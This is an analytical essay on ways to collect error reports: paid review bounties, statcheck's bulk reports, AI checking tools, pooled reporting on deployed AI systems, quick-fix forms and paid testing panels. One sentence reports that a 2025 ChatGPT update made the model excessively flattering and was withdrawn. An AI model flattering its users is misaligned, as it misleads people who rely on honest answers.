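This design depends most on the receiver's time. On July 1, 1996, Knuth sent more than 250 letters, half of them with cheques, about errors that readers had reported since 1981. In November 2026, he temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers with AI tools were sending them faster than he could read them. The vast majority of the recent reports repeated errors that someone else had already sent. If 20 people report the same misprint, Knuth owes only one reward but has 20 messages to read. His lists of errors can't prevent duplicates of reports he hasn't read yet. Publishing reports as they arrive might, because readers could check what others had already sent.

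### Rewards that grow with the error

Paying more for serious errors gives people a reason to look for them, but the payment for minor ones still has to cover the work of reporting them. ERROR, a project that the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched in February 2024, does this by paying reviewers to read a paper before they have found anything. The reviewers check influential papers, mainly in psychology, for mistakes in code, statistics and citations. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, published that August, gives these amounts:

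| Recipient | Reason for payment | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Bonus for errors, larger for more serious ones | Up to 2,500 |
| Author | Answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| Author | Extra if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | 250 |

The fee already pays reviewers for reading the paper, so a reviewer who notices a wrong citation only has to write a line about it, and even a small bonus can cover that work. The author still receives the extra 250 francs if all the errors are minor, and so has no financial reason to dispute a small correction.

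In this scheme's first review, Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. He had checked only a tenth of the surveyed studies, so Wessel had trainees check them all again. They found more mistakes and made new ones. The journal's editor decided that the errors didn't warrant a correction, but ERROR publishes its own reports, so readers can still find them there.

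In a letter that Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *The ERROR project* (2025), Elson wrote that the project had completed four reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion. The team had planned about 100 reviews in four years.

The team struggled early on to find willing authors. By August 2024, it had selected 134 papers and received permission to review 17. Authors who suspect a serious mistake may be the least likely to agree, so the results may not represent psychology papers in general. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Many are doctoral students or recent graduates, and the fee doesn't remove the risk that criticising a senior researcher could harm their careers, even if they are right.

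The University of Bern provided 250,000 francs for 100 planned reviews, or 2,500 each. Reviewing a paper with only minor errors costs up to 1,500 francs plus a small bonus, while a review that earns the largest bonus costs up to 3,750, so the money would cover all 100 only if serious errors were fairly uncommon. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say one of the project's aims is to compare what such checks cost with what they save, including the cost of further research that relies on a flawed paper.

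Spammers can't easily exploit ERROR, because the team chooses the reviewers. A commenter on Gelman's blog wondered whether an author could plant errors and share the bonus with a friend. One of the project's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. An author would also have to plant the error years before the paper became influential enough for ERROR to select it. Exaggeration seems a more realistic problem, because a reviewer earns more if a mistake counts as serious, and the author loses 250 francs. Someone else therefore has to decide how serious it is.

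### When software reports every inconsistency

ERROR pays people to read papers, but a computer can check some kinds of error at almost no cost. Statcheck, a free program, finds statistical results that psychologists reported in a standard format and recalculates their p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Suppose a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.06. The first two numbers give a p-value of about 0.036, so one of the three must be wrong, unless the authors used a different kind of test or adjusted the p-value.

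Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 results published in eight psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers containing such results had at least one inconsistent p-value. In about one paper in eight, an inconsistency might have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Many inconsistencies are probably typing or rounding errors. But several in one paper can be a sign of careless research, according to *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*.

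In 2016, Chris Hartgerink used the program statcheck to post automatic reports about roughly 50,000 psychology papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Because the program did the checking and the writing, each further report took almost no effort, so even very small errors that it could detect were worth reporting.

The authors then had to deal with the reports, even in some cases where statcheck had found nothing wrong. The German Psychological Society objected that authors had no chance to respond before the reports appeared, that some flagged results were correct, and that a mistaken comment was hard to remove. For example, a researcher who had properly adjusted a p-value for multiple comparisons could find it publicly listed as an inconsistency.

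If 50,000 authors each spent 15 minutes on a report, they would spend 12,500 hours. If half of the papers contained no inconsistency, as in Nuijten's sample, half of that time would go to confirming that nothing was wrong. An author who ignored the report would save the 15 minutes but leave a public comment on their work unanswered. Removing the reporter's effort therefore moved much of the work to people who hadn't agreed to do it.

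AI tools can now do this for many more kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI systems on errors in policy research. The share of errors found rose from around 30 percent to 99 percent in about 18 months, though the 99 percent figure comes from tests on single errors. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. At such prices, one person could send findings to thousands of authors, each of whom would still need time to check them.

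Some bulk checkers now try to protect authors. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a public catalogue of AI reviews of more than 1,000 papers, leaves out authors' names for papers it sampled at random and has a form for contesting a review. But the AI read only the main text, so an author may have to explain that a supposedly missing detail is in a supplementary file.

Authors can also run the software themselves before they publish. The same person then makes the report and decides what to do about it, so a false alarm wastes little time and harms nobody's reputation. *A Modular Approach to Research Quality* (2025) describes Metacheck, a newer package that checks each aspect of a paper with a separate module. A journal using such a tool could turn off any module that raised too many false alarms.

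### Counting reports that prove little alone

Software can recalculate a p-value, but many faults in AI systems have no such test, and the person who notices a fault often can't prove it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a system that doesn't require such proof. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action.

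One model for the proposal is VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence, because some people would have developed it anyway. Officials therefore look for conditions that people report more often than officials would expect from the normal rate.

One of the proposal's examples is a program that writes notes during doctors' appointments and repeatedly makes errors in visits about pregnancy complications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors normally report one note in 1,000, including false alarms. A group of hospitals has 4,000 such visits in a month, so it expects 4 reports but receives 12.

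If the reports are independent and the rate hasn't changed, 12 or more would arrive in only about one month in 1,100. About 4 of the 12 probably have nothing to do with a new fault, but the hospitals can investigate without knowing which ones. If doctors report only one in 20 of the affected notes, the other 8 reports would mean that about 160 notes are affected.

The hospitals also have to decide how large a cluster should trigger an investigation. If they track 50 kinds of visit, expect 4 reports a month for each, and investigate whenever 9 arrive, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a month. A cut-off of 12 reduces this to about one every 22 months, but the hospitals will take longer to notice a minor fault.

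This design reduces *c* for the reporter because a report needs no proof. It also brings *L* close to zero because nobody has to accept or reject each report. However, people may leave reporting to others, as in the costly-reporting model.

Junk reports can hide a cluster even if nobody reads them. If spam raises the expected number from 4 to 20, the same 8 additional reports bring the total to 28, and chance would produce at least that many in about one month in 19. Eight people who dislike the program could also create a false cluster, unless each report has to include the record of a real visit. Publicity can create one too, because more people may report a fault after reading about it, even if it has become no more common. Dai and colleagues list differences in reporting rates as a problem that still needs research.

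Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI in June 2025, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields. VAERS has helped researchers discover several side effects. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that dividing the reports by age and sex from the start could have confirmed this sooner. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned but doesn't analyse the complaints together, although academics who did so found trends.

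Social media sometimes serves as an informal count of complaints. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think likes and reposts helped by showing how many people had the same problem. A fault is less likely to spread this way if it affects few users or looks uninteresting in a screenshot.

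Pooling suits small errors that many people encounter separately. It wouldn't help with the wrong dash in one Stack Exchange answer, because a single misprint doesn't form a cluster.

### A separate lane for minor fixes

A website could offer a short form for small corrections beside its ordinary one, and promise neither a reply nor a reward. Reporting then takes a few seconds, a mistaken report doesn't hurt anyone's reputation, and spammers have no payment to gain.

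The receiver also saves time by not having to explain its decisions. Suppose 600 reports arrive in a week. An editor looks at each for five seconds, which takes 50 minutes, and sets aside anything they can't confirm at a glance. If 60 reports are right and each fix takes a minute, the whole job takes less than two hours. Ordinary triage at ten minutes a report would take 100 hours. If 6,000 reports arrive, the editor can handle a random tenth in about the same time as the original 600.

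Small reports can wait indefinitely if they share a queue with serious ones. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a regulator that receives more reports of AI risks than it can handle. They gave each report a priority of

log(1 + accessibility × damage),

where accessibility, from 0 to 1, measures how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. A user's report with an accessibility of 0.7 and a damage of 100 scores 4.3, while an expert's report with 0.3 and 500 scores 5.0 and goes first. The formula leaves out the time each report takes to handle. With the simulation's typical values, the regulator could deal with four ordinary users' reports in the time one expert report takes.

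Handling the highest priorities first reduced serious risks more effectively, but it could neglect problems that the wider community reported and discourage further reports. Reserving an hour or two a week for minor fixes would be a simple way to prevent this.

Knuth's typesetting program, TeX, has something close to such a lane. Volunteers examine bug reports, and the TeX Users Group (TUG) publishes the ones they accept. Knuth isn't expected to look at these until his next periodic revision of the program, and according to the page, he may not consider them bugs or take any action. A second list contains plausible reports that turned out not to be bugs. Users can check both lists before reporting a bug, which should reduce repeats.

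An easy form doesn't make people look for errors. Ruben Arslan, who later helped found ERROR, put up an anonymous form for reporting mistakes in his research. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that it brought in just one submission, a good one that led to a published correction. He then began offering money. A website with thousands of daily readers would probably receive more submissions, because many of them notice errors without looking for them.

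People may also stop using the form if nothing seems to happen. The website could publish a monthly list of the errors it has fixed, which would show people that their reports had an effect without staff having to reply to each one.

Someone could abuse the form by proposing a plausible but false correction, such as a different date, hoping that a hurried editor will accept it. Editors should therefore fix only what they can confirm and leave the rest for ordinary triage. They also need a way to escalate a serious fault that someone has described as a misprint.

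### People whose job is to report everything

Ordinary readers decide for themselves whether an error is worth mentioning. An operator can instead pay a few people to read the material and list every error they see, whether or not it seems worth mentioning. This is the paid version of the panel in the costly-reporting model.

It matters whether the operator pays people for each bug they report or for their time. Tester Work, a software-testing company, describes both methods in its *Standard Payout Guide*. In exploratory tests, testers earn $2 for a low-severity bug, $4 for medium, $6 for high and $8 for critical. In scripted tests, they earn $8 an hour once they have completed every assigned case.

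A tester who values their time at $8 an hour won't report a low-severity bug in an exploratory test if writing it up takes more than 15 minutes. Paying testers by the hour removes this deterrent, as long as the pay covers the extra time. But they earn no more for looking closely, so they could complete the test cases with as little attention as possible.

Planted errors can help with this second problem. If an operator hides 20 small errors in the material and a panel member lists only two, that person probably isn't reading carefully. The operator should ask for complete lists and pay panel members according to the share of planted errors they find. It shouldn't also pay for each item, because that would encourage them to pad their lists, and it should deduct something for plainly false claims.

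Dedicated checkers can find many problems in material that many people have already used. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative that examines published trials. The initiative's first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity in trials cited by 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles. These violations aren't necessarily small, and the figures don't show how many earlier readers had noticed. But the results suggest that wide readership is a poor substitute for a systematic check.

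The operator has to pay a panel's members and spend time reading their lists, so a panel can cover only a sample of a large website. It resists spam because only its members can submit reports through it, so a passing reader who notices an error needs another way to report it.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Spam resistance | Cost to the reporter | Cost to the receiver | Effect on small corrections |
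|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | High if the amount exceeds what spammers would risk | Effort, and money at risk | Triage and handling payments | Loses those with little reward |
| Small fixed reward | High against invented errors, low against repeats | A short message | Reading every report | Rewards them as much as large ones |
| Fee plus a bonus for severity, as in ERROR | High, because the operator chooses the reviewers | Small once the fee covers the reading, apart from the career risk | Fees, bonuses and disputes over severity | Records them, but only in selected papers |
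| Software checking in bulk | Low if anyone can send the results | Almost none | High, and often on people who didn't ask for reports | Finds most errors of the kinds it can test |
| Pooled reports | Moderate against scattered junk, low against coordinated reports | A few lines, without proof | Analysing the counts and investigating clusters | Finds repeated errors but misses single ones |
| Separate lane without replies or rewards | Moderate, because spam earns nothing but can still flood the form | A few seconds | A short, regular check | Lets obvious single errors through |
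| Paid panel | High, because only members can report | Time that the operator pays for | Wages, long lists and tests of attention | Finds many, but only in what the panel reads |
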